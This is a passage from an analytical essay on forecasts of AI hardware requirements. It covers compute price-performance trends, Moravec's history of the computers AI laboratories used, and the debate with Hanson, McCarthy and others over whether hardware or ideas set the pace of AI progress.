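| Graphics processors, 32-bit peak speed, 2011–2017 (AI Impacts) | 10–16 years | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Graphics processors, benchmark scores, to early 2017 (AI Impacts) | 12 years | 3.7 years |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 5.8 years | 1.7 years |

A thousandfold gap takes 12 years to close at the fastest of these rates and 37 years at the benchmark rate.

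For the 2011–2017 estimate, AI Impacts collected the theoretical peak speeds and launch prices of graphics processors, the cheapest source of computation it could find. It checked the result against benchmarks from Passmark, a company that tests computer hardware and publishes speeds and current prices. Archived copies of Passmark's list show how the best speed per dollar changed over time. The two methods agree well, and neither shows any slowing within the period. The break with the faster trend may therefore have come earlier, or may be partly due to the different measures used in the longer series.

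Epoch AI's newer estimate is that price-performance grows 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%, but it covers only twelve quarters. Price-performance grew about 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips. A forecaster using only the data up to mid-2024 would have calculated a doubling time of about 12 years. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gave Epoch's earlier estimate, which implies a doubling every 2.6 years. A longer comparison supports the newer figure. Nvidia's GB300, on sale since 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 of 2016, which is also close to 49% growth a year.

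The period is therefore only part of the explanation, and a larger part is probably what each series counts as an operation. AI Impacts counted arithmetic on 32-bit numbers, while chip makers have put much of their effort since 2017 into units that multiply matrices of shorter numbers. Nvidia's Titan V, one of the first graphics cards with such units, ran at 110 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10¹² FLOP/s) on deep-learning work but only 13.8 in 32-bit arithmetic, according to De Maesschalck (2017), in *NVIDIA TITAN V delivers 5120 Volta cores for $2,999*. Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so two 16-bit operations count the same as one 32-bit operation. The Titan V's 16-bit matrix units still score four times as high as its 32-bit arithmetic on this measure. Epoch's count is more relevant for neural networks, though a program that needs 32-bit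 numbers would not get all the gains it shows.

AI Impacts and Epoch also measure price differently. AI Impacts tried to use the launch price and looked for the cheapest hardware on offer. Epoch estimates what buyers paid for the chip, excluding the rest of the server, and averages over all spending. Most of that spending goes to Nvidia, which has high profit margins. For chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves, Epoch uses the cost of obtaining them from the manufacturer, so they appear cheaper than they would be for an outside customer.

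Renters, by contrast, have recently been getting less computing power per dollar. A one-year contract for an H100, Nvidia's main AI chip of 2023, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to figures from the chip analysts SemiAnalysis quoted by IntuitionLabs. A dollar of rent therefore bought 28% less computing power after five months. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that the median advertised price for the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although the mix of chips and sellers changed over that period. These prices reflect a shortage, and in the long run competition should pull rents back towards the cost of the hardware. But rents are the relevant measure for forecasting what a laboratory can afford next year.

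Every purchase-price series based on peak speed also leaves out improvements in how well programs use the chips. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing power of the chips had grown 2.6-fold. The useful work a dollar buys may therefore be growing considerably faster than 49% a year, at least for AI agents.

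### How the thousand-dollar forecasts did

Moravec's date was about right if a graphics card counts. Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090 went on sale on 12 October 2022 (Burnes, 2022, *GeForce RTX 4090 Out Now*) at a starting price of $1,599 (The FPS Review). Its peak in 32-bit arithmetic is 82.6 teraflop/s, or 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. The best earlier cards in the same family had reached only 35.6 and 40 teraflop/s (3DTested, *Nvidia Announces RTX 4090 Coming October 12, RTX 4080 Later*), so the 4090 was the first consumer graphics card near 10¹⁴ operations per second. Its price was roughly $900 in 1998 money, not including the computer needed to run it.

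Other ways of counting give earlier dates. If deep-learning operations count, the Titan V passed 10¹⁴ in December 2017, at a price of $2,999. Thubron (2017) calls it a desktop card, but NVIDIA (2017) aimed it at researchers and scientists. The date also depends on how MIPS are converted to FLOP/s. Grace's formula, fitted to past computers, converts 100 million MIPS to only 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, a level the RTX 3090 reached in 2020. All of these dates fall before 2030.

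A graphics card comes near its peak performance only when thousands of small processors can work in parallel. The comparison is much less favourable for the general-purpose processors that Moravec was measuring. In 2009 he put a home computer at about 10,000 MIPS and thought closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which moved his date to between 2029 and 2039. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown he described and found that hardware prices in 2015 still fitted his original graph. Moravec's forecast came true because specialised hardware kept its advantage. When the commentator Dan Clemmensen suggested in 1998 that the cheap machine need not be general-purpose, Moravec agreed that specialised hardware sometimes helped and gave graphics hardware as an example, but thought its advantage "may be fleeting".

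Memory is a more serious shortfall. Moravec estimated that the brain stores the equivalent of 100 million megabytes. The RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, about 1/4,000 of that. He also warned that machines with too little memory for their speed seem fast but can run only small programs. So the card confirms his forecast for the price of arithmetic, but provides little evidence about whether $1,000 buys everything a brain-like program would need.

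The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same $1,000 measure with a higher requirement. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in a passage that Grace quotes, he wrote that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough for "functional emulation of human intelligence". He expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020, but it did not. One of the best-value cards of 2023, AMD's RX 7600, cost $270 and ran at 21.4 teraflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic. That is 7.9 × 10¹³ flop/s per $1,000, seven doublings short of Kurzweil's requirement. At Epoch's rate, $1,000 would buy enough in about 2035. Even at Nvidia's highest figure for the RTX 4090, 1,321 teraflop/s on low-precision numbers, $1,000 buys only a twelfth of the requirement.

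*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), the forum post that supplies the AMD figures, draws a more favourable conclusion. It adds the card to Kurzweil's graph of the twentieth century, finds that the trend has continued "essentially unabated", and argues that doubling times of two to three years are poor predictors of future growth. Both readings fit the data because the graph covers so many powers of ten that a point a hundredfold below the forecast can still look close to the curve. AI Impacts makes the general point that figures wrong by a factor of ten are good enough to establish a trend over 75 years, but useless for checking whether the last five years have kept to it.

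## The computers AI researchers used from 1960 to 1998

A price series shows how much computing a fixed budget buys, but during the first thirty years of AI research the money spent on each machine fell almost as fast as the price of computing. Moravec thought this explained why AI made so little progress in those years. He argued that AI programs improve at the same pace as the computers researchers use. By his account, general computing power grew a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to AI programs "barely budged from 1 MIPS".

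The table gives Moravec's figures for the computers in AI laboratories. The last column has independent ratings from McCallum's *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, a list of speeds and prices in which the VAX-11/780 scores 1.

| Machine | Period of use in AI | Cost | MIPS (Moravec) | Rating (McCallum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 704 | 1950s | comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | "a good fraction" of 1 | 0.006 |
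| PDP-1 and PDP-6 | 1960s | a few million dollars | "a good fraction" of 1 | 0.003 (PDP-1) |
| PDP-10, KA model | late 1960s and 1970s | $500,000 | just under 1 | 0.20 |
| PDP-10, KL model | late 1970s | a gift to Stanford | 1.5 | 1.47 |
| VAX | early 1980s | $100,000 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Sun-3 workstation | mid-1980s | $10,000 | 1 | |
| Low-end personal computer | 1990 | $1,000 | 1 | |
| Computers for AI and robotics | 1994 | | 30 | |
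| Computers for AI and robotics | 1998 | | 500 | |

### Why the machines got cheaper instead of faster

The few AI centres of the 1950s had the largest computers of the day. The US government hoped for quick results, including automatic translation from Russian. The first programs were disappointing, but Sputnik's launch in 1957 had made the government wary of another technological surprise, so it kept paying for medium-sized machines. Support for military research fell sharply as the Vietnam War ended, and AI laboratories used ageing PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Funding improved somewhat in the early 1980s, but many more groups were sharing it.

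Moravec gives round figures for the decline in spending in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). An AI laboratory's computer cost about $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s, $100,000 in the early 1980s and $10,000 in the late 1980s. The personal computer of 1990 cost $1,000, a ten-thousandth of the mid-1960s price. If price-performance rose a hundred thousandfold over the same period, power per machine rose only tenfold. That fits Moravec's chart *The big freeze* (1998), where AI computers climb from 0.1 to 1 MIPS around 1960 and then stay level. Spending stopped declining in 1990 because nobody needed a computer cheaper than $1,000. From then on, power per machine could grow as fast as price-performance.

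Moravec writes in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000) that AI researchers in the early 1960s used the same class of supercomputer as physicists at the weapons laboratories, but that the laboratories then upgraded repeatedly.

Another reason, besides money, was that John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, did not believe AI needed faster machines and passed this view on to his students. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec also wrote that researchers avoided calling their computers inadequate because funders might then decide that AI was impractical. Some groups did try to build cheap special-purpose machines for robot vision. According to Moravec's reply to Hanson, these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

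### Slow progress as evidence about hardware

If matching the brain takes 100 million MIPS, a laboratory with 1 MIPS was 26.6 doublings short. Its programs would have failed whether human-level AI was decades away or impossible, so their failure isn't evidence for either. Moravec's history therefore weakens the argument of many experienced researchers, who expected human-level AI to take centuries because the first fifty years had produced so little.

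Bostrom quoted Moravec's account and concluded from it that computers in the 1970s had about as much computing power as insects and "achieved approximately insect-level intelligence". He thought AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s had little bearing on its prospects because the cause, hardware stuck at about 10⁶ operations per second, was gone.

The argument is a good reason to discount the early failures if the hardware requirement is roughly right. It is a much weaker reason to expect success once the hardware is available, because researchers may still lack the program.

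Forecasters also risk explaining every disappointment by raising the requirement. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls putting the requirement at 10¹² operations per second in the 1970s, 10¹³ in the 1980s and 10¹⁴ in the 1990s. He had reasons for each change, but together they delay the date when computers meet the requirement by 6.6 doublings. His first forecast was far too early. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), he expected the cost of computing to fall a thousandfold in ten years, enough to close what he then thought was a millionfold gap. He believed $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10. By his later figures, $1,000 still bought only 1 MIPS in 1990.

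### Checking the early speeds

Moravec's flat line depends on the speeds of the earliest machines, which are hard to establish. People did not commonly measure speed in MIPS until the 1980s, as Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) points out. McCallum's ratings for the IBM 704 and the PDP-1 come from Kenneth Knight, who calculated speeds from about thirty characteristics of each computer, such as how long it took to do various kinds of arithmetic. Knight weighted these to represent typical scientific or commercial work, according to Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* (2023). For the KA-10, McCallum used a similar list by Edward Lias.

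By these ratings, the early machines were far slower than "a good fraction of a MIPS". Knight's weights may underrate a small machine like the PDP-1, but McCallum also lists a simpler measure, the time each computer took to add two numbers. This was 24 microseconds for the IBM 704 and 10 for the PDP-1, so a program that did nothing but add would have run at 0.04 MIPS on the first and 0.1 MIPS on the second.

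Moravec's figure for the PDP-10 also looks too high. In 1976 he assumed that the KA model executed one instruction per microsecond (1 MIPS), and he called the resulting estimate of its power an extreme upper bound. McCallum's rating is a fifth of that.

His figure for computing in general is about right. The fastest machine McCallum lists for 1960, the Univac LARC, has a rating of 0.076, and the Cray-1 supercomputer of 1978 has a rating of 86. This is a doubling every 21 months, or slightly more than a hundred-thousandfold increase over thirty years at that rate.

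AI computers therefore did improve in the 1960s, though from a much lower level than Moravec thought. The long stall did happen, starting in about 1968. Over the next seventeen years or so, the computers in AI laboratories went from 0.2 MIPS to about 1 MIPS, while the fastest computers improved several hundredfold. A former KL-10 user who commented on the 2023 Shape of Code post also remembers computers getting cheaper but no faster in the decade after 1975. He calls 1 MIPS a gross overestimate for the VAX. If he is right, the PDP-10s were also slower than estimated, because McCallum rates them relative to the VAX, and the trend is just as flat.

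These speeds are for whole machines, however. In 1976 Moravec estimated that time-sharing, in which many people use one computer at once, left each user with about a tenth of its power. A researcher who moved from a shared PDP-10 to a personal workstation gained much more than the table suggests, at least during working hours. (The KL-10 user had the whole machine to himself at night and at weekends.)

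The corrections help Moravec's argument by showing that the pioneers had even less computing power than he thought, which makes it easier to blame their failures on hardware. But they also hurt it, because a laboratory that replaced a PDP-1 with a KL-10 got a machine at least fifteen times as fast. If computing power determines how fast AI advances, the field should have advanced noticeably between 1960 and the late 1970s. It did advance somewhat, and by 1978 Moravec could cite a program that was in many ways better at calculus than most people, and others that understood spoken commands from a vocabulary of a hundred words.

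### The rise in the 1990s

Workstations had become faster before 1990, the year Moravec gives for the end of the stall. A University of York web page, *computer hardware timelines*, lists a Sun workstation at 3 MIPS in 1987 and another at 12 MIPS in 1989. Moravec wrote in a 1998 paper that widely available computers reached 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s. His 1990 figure of 1 MIPS is for a $1,000 personal computer, but at least some of his later figures seem to be for more expensive machines.

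The growth rate depends heavily on the starting point. Growth from 1 MIPS in 1990 to 500 in 1998 is a doubling every 11 months, but starting from 12 MIPS in 1989 makes it every 20 months. In the *Peek* chapter, Moravec gives lower figures for personal computers of 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997, a doubling about every 14 months.

This uncertainty shifts a forecast by more than a decade. Going from 500 MIPS to Moravec's requirement takes 17.6 doublings. Researchers' machines would have reached it in 2015 or 2016 at one doubling a year, the rate he gives for the 1990s, but not until 2027 at one every 20 months. *AI's Sudden Boil*, a later caption for his chart, says that power doubled yearly from 1990 and reached 1,000 MIPS in 2000. But going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 1,000 in 2000 is only one doubling in two years, which is closer to the slower rate.

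The same figures give a rough estimate of the access lag. In 1978 the largest scientific computers were about 100 times as fast as the KA-10, a lead of 6.6 doublings, or nearly 12 years at the pace of the time. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 was about 3,000 times as fast as a 500-MIPS machine, which is also a lead of nearly 12 years at one doubling a year. Judging by these two cases, Bostrom's allowance of up to a decade was slightly too short, although graphics cards later made the wait much shorter for programs that suited them.

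### Computer chess as a test

Moravec used chess to test his explanation because it was the most visible part of AI that kept its access to fast machines. Computer companies lent their best hardware for the publicity. Some of the Control Data and Cray machines that played chess were being tested before delivery to weapons laboratories. Between 1956 and 1997, chess computers went from a rating of about 800, a beginner's level, to over 2,700, the level of a world champion. The number of move sequences they could explore grew ten-millionfold. In March 1977, a program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open on a computer about 20 times as fast as earlier chess machines.

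Moravec's figure of 3 million MIPS for Deep Blue comes from its search speed. Its 256 special-purpose chips helped it examine 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 million MIPS to match that speed. Deep Blue's general-purpose processors ran at only about 1,000 MIPS, and AI laboratories at the time had a few hundred MIPS, roughly a ten-thousandth of Moravec's figure. His figure would have been lower if ordinary chess programs had needed fewer instructions per position.

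Chess is good evidence that computing power can drive progress, but it is an unusually favourable case because its rules are exact and a faster machine can look further ahead. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computer scientist who commented on Moravec's paper, argued that finding the right structure for a program is fairly easy in chess, harder in Go and harder still in everyday thinking. Go supports his point because its best programs still lost to good amateurs eight years after Deep Blue's victory, although computers had become much faster. Results had also differed between tasks on the same type of machine. In 1958 the IBM 704 ran a chess program that Moravec says played atrociously, along with a checkers program that learned well enough to beat a state champion.

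Fields that succeeded only in the 1990s provide a second test. Around 1980 a Stanford robot took five hours to cover 30 metres, and by the late 1990s robot vehicles with about 100 MIPS could follow roads on long trips. In 1992 the speech program Sphinx II understood several thousand words from any English speaker, using a 15-MIPS workstation and 100 MIPS of special circuitry. In 1996 the program EQP proved an algebra conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS, so a 1-MIPS computer would have needed nearly five years. Learning methods were also improving, so hardware does not explain all of this progress, but none of the 1990s programs would have been practical on the machines of the 1970s.

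### Was early AI short of hardware or of knowledge?

McCarthy, who was Moravec's adviser at Stanford, rejected the hardware explanation in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976). He thought that with the ideas of the time, even a billion times the processing power might not produce human-level intelligence, and that existing computers could produce it if people programmed them well enough. Moravec remembers him joking that the field needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". But McCarthy accepted that the shortest path to AI might include the millionfold increase Moravec wanted.

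Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known and that computers were just too slow to run them. McCarthy's best argument against this was that a slow computer can run the same program as a fast one, given enough memory and time. On Moravec's estimates, a PDP-10 took 160 seconds to apply one simple operation to a million-point image, and human vision applied about a thousand such operations. Fully processing one image should therefore take 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, or about nine hours on the newer KL-10. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so he should have been able to demonstrate his solution.

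This is a strong objection to the claim that anyone knew how to solve the problem, but a weaker one to the claim that slow hardware held up research, because researchers usually find a working program by trying many that fail. In his 1976 essay, Moravec argued that more power would let them compare rival methods by experiment. He compared AI to flight, where a powerful enough engine will lift even a badly shaped wing and designers can improve the shape later. A program that took nine hours to process an image would have needed about a thousand years to learn from a million of them.

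Hanson objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Progress had followed computer speed in chess, vision, speech and handwriting, but many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they needed so much computing. They had chosen problems where they thought the obstacle was a program's lack of knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason why progress on those problems should keep pace with hardware. Duch pointed out that Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second but had achieved little. He considered speed necessary, but thought AI also needed ways to represent complex knowledge and common sense.

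Moravec replied to Hanson that McCarthy and others had made "a giant mistake" by trying to reproduce only the conscious surface of human thought. Most intuition is unconscious, he said, and requires trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether researchers would acquire those terabytes as quickly as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous computing power, but maintained that computing power set the pace of progress under current conditions. He hoped that a commercial robot industry would gather much of the necessary data.

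Moravec replied to Duch that nobody expects human intelligence from a mouse, whose brain is only a thousand times smaller than ours, while AI's computers had been a hundred million times too weak. This supports the need for scale, which Duch had already granted. Moravec's position in *Ripples and Puddles* leaves more room for his critics. He wrote that the idea that hardware is sufficient and only concepts are missing "can seem plausible for reasoning" but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second.

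McCarthy was probably right that the ideas of 1976 were inadequate. A single graphics card can now perform about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second, roughly a billion times the speed of a PDP-10, and nobody expects a 1976 program to become intelligent on one. There is no comparable evidence for his claim that the computers of 1976 would have been enough. Hanson's distinction between fields short of computing power and fields short of knowledge has also become less clear, since language models use computing power to acquire a great deal of knowledge from text.

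MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that better algorithms depend on computing power. Researchers had many of the essential ideas long before they could test them properly. Around 1990, for example, Jeffrey Elman proposed using a type of neural network to model the next piece of a text, much as language models do today. MIT FutureTech argues that with more computing power and training data, researchers would have seen impressive results and learned sooner which ideas to pursue. The need for data supports Hanson's view, because researchers with faster computers in 1990 would still have lacked the huge collections of digital text that language models learn from.

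## Whether the typical or the best-equipped researcher sets the pace

Moravec's flat line at 1 MIPS describes the machine that a typical AI researcher used, but a few researchers had much faster ones. In March 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked Moravec which machines his argument was about. Progress might follow the median researcher's computer or the most powerful computer that any AI researcher has.

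Choosing between the typical and the best-equipped researcher could change a forecast by more than a decade. At one doubling a year, the typical research machine of 1998 would reach Moravec's requirement in 2015 or 2016. Deep Blue was only five doublings short in 1997, which gives a date of 2002, but it had that much power only for chess. Starting from its general-purpose processors gives 2013 or 2014, only about two years before the typical machine. A forecaster who uses the most powerful machine therefore has to decide whether to count one built for a single task.

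### What each answer implies

Hanson pointed out that if the median sets the pace, funders could speed up AI greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing all the others. A funder could even raise the median without buying anything, by dismissing everyone who has a slow machine. Nobody would expect that to make discoveries come faster, so the median can't itself cause progress. At most it indicates how large a program most researchers can try.

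If the best-equipped AI researchers set the pace, Moravec's history covers the wrong machines, and he would need to show what those researchers had between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought that some had used Connection Machines before 1990. Moravec answered that only a few exceptional areas ever had supercomputer power. The Connection Machines that AI laboratories received suited few of their programs, and even the smallest version of the more flexible CM-5 that followed cost a few million dollars, more than any AI project he knew of could afford. He also said that all of "the few millions" spent on AI over the decades would not have bought a serious supercomputer. That is hard to reconcile with his own figure of $10 million for a single laboratory's computer in the mid-1960s.

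Neither answer fits the record well. The chess programmers' access to Cray supercomputers did not advance robot vision, because a fast machine mainly helps the people who can run their own programs on it. The line between typical and best-equipped researchers was also less sharp than Hanson's question suggests. Moravec had sometimes run learning programs on a few dozen workstations at once, for weeks over the holidays, and said many others had too. Using thirty-two workstations amounts to five doublings of the computing power of one. He couldn't control a robot that way from day to day, because their users complained that he was slowing them down.

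Moravec also quantified Hanson's proposal. Confiscating the equipment of 99% of AI sites and giving it to the remaining 1% would have multiplied the computing power of each remaining researcher by 100, "about a seven year advantage" at one doubling a year. But he expected the political fallout to cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that by Moravec's logic the scheme would still be worthwhile, because each remaining researcher would have ten times as much power, which is worth 3.3 years. He asked whether Moravec endorsed the idea, for the present as well as the past, but Moravec did not say yes.

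Seven years is too low an estimate for most of the period in dispute, because AI researchers' machines were not doubling in power every year during the stall. By Moravec's figures, they passed 100 MIPS only in the mid-1990s. A hundredfold increase in 1975 would therefore have put the few researchers who received it about twenty years ahead, assuming that the pooled money could buy a machine 100 times as fast. If power per researcher were all that mattered, AI could have had many of the advances of the 1990s in the 1970s at no extra cost. Either everyone overlooked this opportunity, or the number of researchers matters too.

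### Moravec's four scenarios

Ten days after Hanson's first comments, Moravec posted a small model of the trade-off. In it, a researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a baseline workstation with full support. The workstation has 100 MIPS in year 1, and human-level AI needs 10⁸ MIPS. Computing power is proportional to the money spent on the machine, and the cost of a given amount of computing power halves every year.

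The gap is a factor of a million, or 20 doublings, so a researcher with a baseline workstation has enough power in about year 20. (Counting from year 1 gives year 21, but the same shift applies to every scenario.) With 1,000 researchers, the field costs $200 million a year, half for salaries and half for machines. Moravec then dismisses some of the researchers and divides their machine budgets among those who remain. The last two columns of the table are calculated from his figures. The final column shows how productive each researcher must be per year, relative to the 1,000-person field, for every team to make the same discoveries by the time its hardware is powerful enough.

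| Researchers | Machine budget per researcher | Hardware suffices | Researcher-years available (arithmetic) | Discoveries needed per researcher-year (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 a year | year 20 | 20,000 | 1 |
| 500 | $200,000 a year | year 19 | 9,500 | 2.1 |
| 125 | $800,000 a year | year 17 | 2,125 | 9.4 |
| 10 | $10 million a year | year 14 | 140 | 143 |

Cutting the field in half saves one year and roughly doubles what each remaining researcher must achieve. Cutting it to ten people saves six years but requires each of them to be 143 times as productive. The years saved grow with the logarithm of the reduction factor, while the required productivity grows faster than the factor itself because the remaining researchers also have less time. Moravec advised picking the best ten, but their talent would have to make them far more productive than typical researchers.

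He reallocates only the machine budget. When 500 researchers leave, their $50 million in salaries drops out of the model, and total spending falls to $150 million a year. Spending the salaries on machines as well would give each of the remaining 500 three times the baseline power instead of twice, and bring the hardware date forward by another 0.6 years. For 125 researchers the gain is 0.9 years, and for ten it is one year. The gain can't exceed one year for any team size, because salaries are half of the original budget and adding them can at most double the money for machines.

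Without that change, the smallest team is also the cheapest. Ten researchers cost $101 million a year, or about $1.4 billion over 14 years, compared with $4 billion for the full field over 20 years. A model in which the least effort brings the earliest success is clearly incomplete, and Moravec acknowledged this by adding to each scenario the condition that the remaining researchers "can pull the accelerated load".

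He also noted that the ten researchers' AI would cost $10 million a year to run, which few uses would justify. At his rate of decline, the cost would take 6.6 years to fall to $100,000, the annual cost of a researcher. That would be year 20 or 21, about when the full field's workstations would become powerful enough anyway. Pooling machines therefore brings forward the first AI, but not the first one as cheap as a person. A forecaster who wants to date widespread automation can ignore pooling, unless the expensive early AI does something more valuable than one person's work.

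### Typewriters and monkeys

Moravec rejected the ten-person scenario because he thought ten people could not do enough trial and error. Many contributions depend on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". He saw AI as a repeat of the evolution of natural intelligence, with engineers in place of natural selection. He estimated that information technology was retracing the evolution of nervous systems about 10 million times as fast, and he attributed this speed to hundreds of thousands of workers who had made frequent small contributions and occasional large ones.

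Suppose, for illustration, that researchers find a certain kind of necessary idea once in every 2,000 researcher-years, on average. The full field, with 20,000 researcher-years, can expect to find ten such ideas. The ten-person team, with 140, has about a 7% chance of finding at least one. Better researchers would have better odds, but they would need to be many times better to match the field.

This is a good argument against the extreme case, but Moravec's numbers complicate it. His hundreds of thousands of workers are in information technology generally, while his model has only 1,000 AI researchers. If the rest of the industry provides most of the lottery tickets, dismissing AI researchers loses fewer of them than the model implies. He also estimated that evolution needed at most about 10¹⁸ "survival experiments" to produce intelligence. Matching that number even in 20,000 researcher-years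 would require 50 trillion experiments per researcher-year. So either engineers need far fewer trials than evolution did, as Moravec partly assumed, or their computers must run most of the trials automatically. In the second case, the number of trials depends more on total computing power than on the number of people.

Moravec expected competition between companies to find the best trade-off between giving researchers more computing power and hiring more researchers, or "faster typewriters and more monkeys". He guessed that a company, "maybe Microsoft or someone else", would greatly increase the computing power available to its researchers, and that this would speed up their work somewhat, though not in proportion.

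Meta later made almost exactly this bet. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that the company's new AI laboratory would have "by far the greatest compute per researcher" (quoted in Social Media Today). He also wanted a small staff of 50 to 100 people, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg's AI Lab Has 'Few Seats on the Boat'*. By June 2026 he was saying that one or two dozen researchers could be enough for a breakthrough (Çıtak, 2026, *Zuckerberg says small elite teams can drive major AI breakthroughs*).

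The results so far are mixed. In *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Bosworth said that the laboratory's latest model had been well received, but the company was still renting models from competitors. His explanation for the disappointment of the earlier Llama 4 is more relevant to Moravec's argument. He said Meta had put all its exploratory work into Llama 3, so nobody there was trying the new approaches that rival laboratories were pursuing, and it fell behind on several of them. Meta seems to have tried too few ideas despite having plenty of computing power. However, this is one executive's account of one company, and the new laboratory was only about a year old. The effect of more computing power per researcher is also hard to separate from the effect of hiring better people, since Zuckerberg told an interviewer that it helps with recruitment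 as well as with the work (Newser, *Zuckerberg*).

### Hanson's missing production function

Hanson called the four scenarios "the start of a model". To complete it, Moravec would have to say how many trials the discoveries take, what each trial costs and how the number of trials depends on the number of researchers. Better still would be what economists call a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. Here the output would be successful trials per year, and the inputs would be researchers and the MIPS of their machines. With that formula, the number of trials needed and the expected improvement in hardware, one could calculate the best research plan. (Economists have since applied such functions to AI research, as in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*.)

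Hanson's request points to a problem with pooling, even without an estimated formula. The machine budget is $100 million a year in all four scenarios, so the field has the same total computing power in any given year however many researchers share it. If a researcher with 100 times the power makes discoveries exactly 100 times as fast, ten such researchers discover as much in a year as 1,000 with baseline machines, and pooling doesn't change when the discoveries are complete. If the gain is less than proportional, as Moravec guessed it would be at Microsoft, pooling slows discovery. It can still bring AI sooner, but only if the full field would have finished its discoveries well before the hardware was ready.

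Hanson added that if there were no "diseconomies" in the number of workers, so that doubling the staff always doubled the output, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. This follows from the premise. If the discoveries take 20,000 researcher-years, a million researchers could finish them in about a week, so waiting would hardly delay AI. Waiting would also save money. At the 10% return that Moravec uses elsewhere in his model, setting aside enough at the start to pay for all the work in year 20 would cost about a third as much as funding 1,000 researchers for all 20 years.

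Nobody would adopt this plan, because research has to happen partly in sequence. In *Why early singularities are softer*, Anders Sandberg (2010) doubted that 10,000 people working for one year could beat 1,000 people working for ten. Researchers have to design and run each experiment, and they often can't choose the next one until they have the result. As evidence that adding resources has limited effect, he noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, while machine intelligence had improved far less.

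Diseconomies of scale weaken the case for hiring everyone at the end, but they also make moderate cuts in staff less harmful. If 1,000 researchers get in one another's way or repeat one another's work, 500 may discover well over half as much. This is the most favourable case for Moravec's second scenario, but it barely helps the team of ten.

### The later of two dates

AI needs both sufficient hardware and discoveries about how to use it, so it arrives when the later of the two does. The following example shows how this changes Moravec's results. It assumes, purely for illustration, that the discoveries take 5,000 researcher-years and that a researcher's output does not depend on the machine. The hardware dates are Moravec's, and the other columns are calculated.

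| Researchers | Hardware suffices | Discoveries complete | AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | year 20 | year 5 | year 20 |
| 500 | year 19 | year 10 | year 19 |
| 125 | year 17 | year 40 | year 40 |
| 10 | year 14 | year 500 | year 500 |

Under these assumptions, halving the field helps, because the discoveries would otherwise be finished before the hardware was ready. But cutting it to 125 researchers delays AI by twenty years. The best size is about 275, at which the discoveries and the hardware both arrive just after year 18. It would be safer to have too many researchers than too few, because a planner who knew exactly how many researcher-years were needed would gain less than two years by pooling, while one who guessed badly could lose decades.

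The choice between the median and the maximum matters to a forecaster only if sufficient hardware arrives after the necessary discoveries. The maximum then gives the date of the first AI, provided that the people with the best machine also know what to run on it. If the discoveries come later, a faster machine for the best-equipped researcher won't bring AI sooner unless it speeds up the discoveries. McCarthy believed that existing computers were sufficient, so on his view neither measure would help predict AI.

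Some forecasts connect the two dates with a fixed delay. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) describes a common argument that cheap hardware will exceed the brain's computing power within several decades and that the software will probably follow within another two decades, giving human-level AI before 2060. Critics usually attack the assumed delay.

There is some reason to expect a connection, however. In *Why does hardware grow like algorithms* (2013), Hanson noted that algorithms seemed to have improved at about the same rate as computers. On one production-planning problem, faster processors produced a thousandfold gain over 15 years, and better algorithms a 43,000-fold gain. The similar rates puzzled Hanson because large companies design hardware, while many small groups invent algorithms. One possible explanation he considered is that researchers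 always have plenty of decent ideas but can explore most of them only when hardware improves. Discoveries would then follow hardware automatically, though not every discovery needs a large machine.

He later added that people may already know better algorithms that are worth using only on bigger computers. The two explanations favour different measures. If researchers have to search through many ideas, the computing power available across the whole field matters, and the typical machine is a reasonable guide. If the better algorithm is already known, one person with a big enough computer can show that it works.

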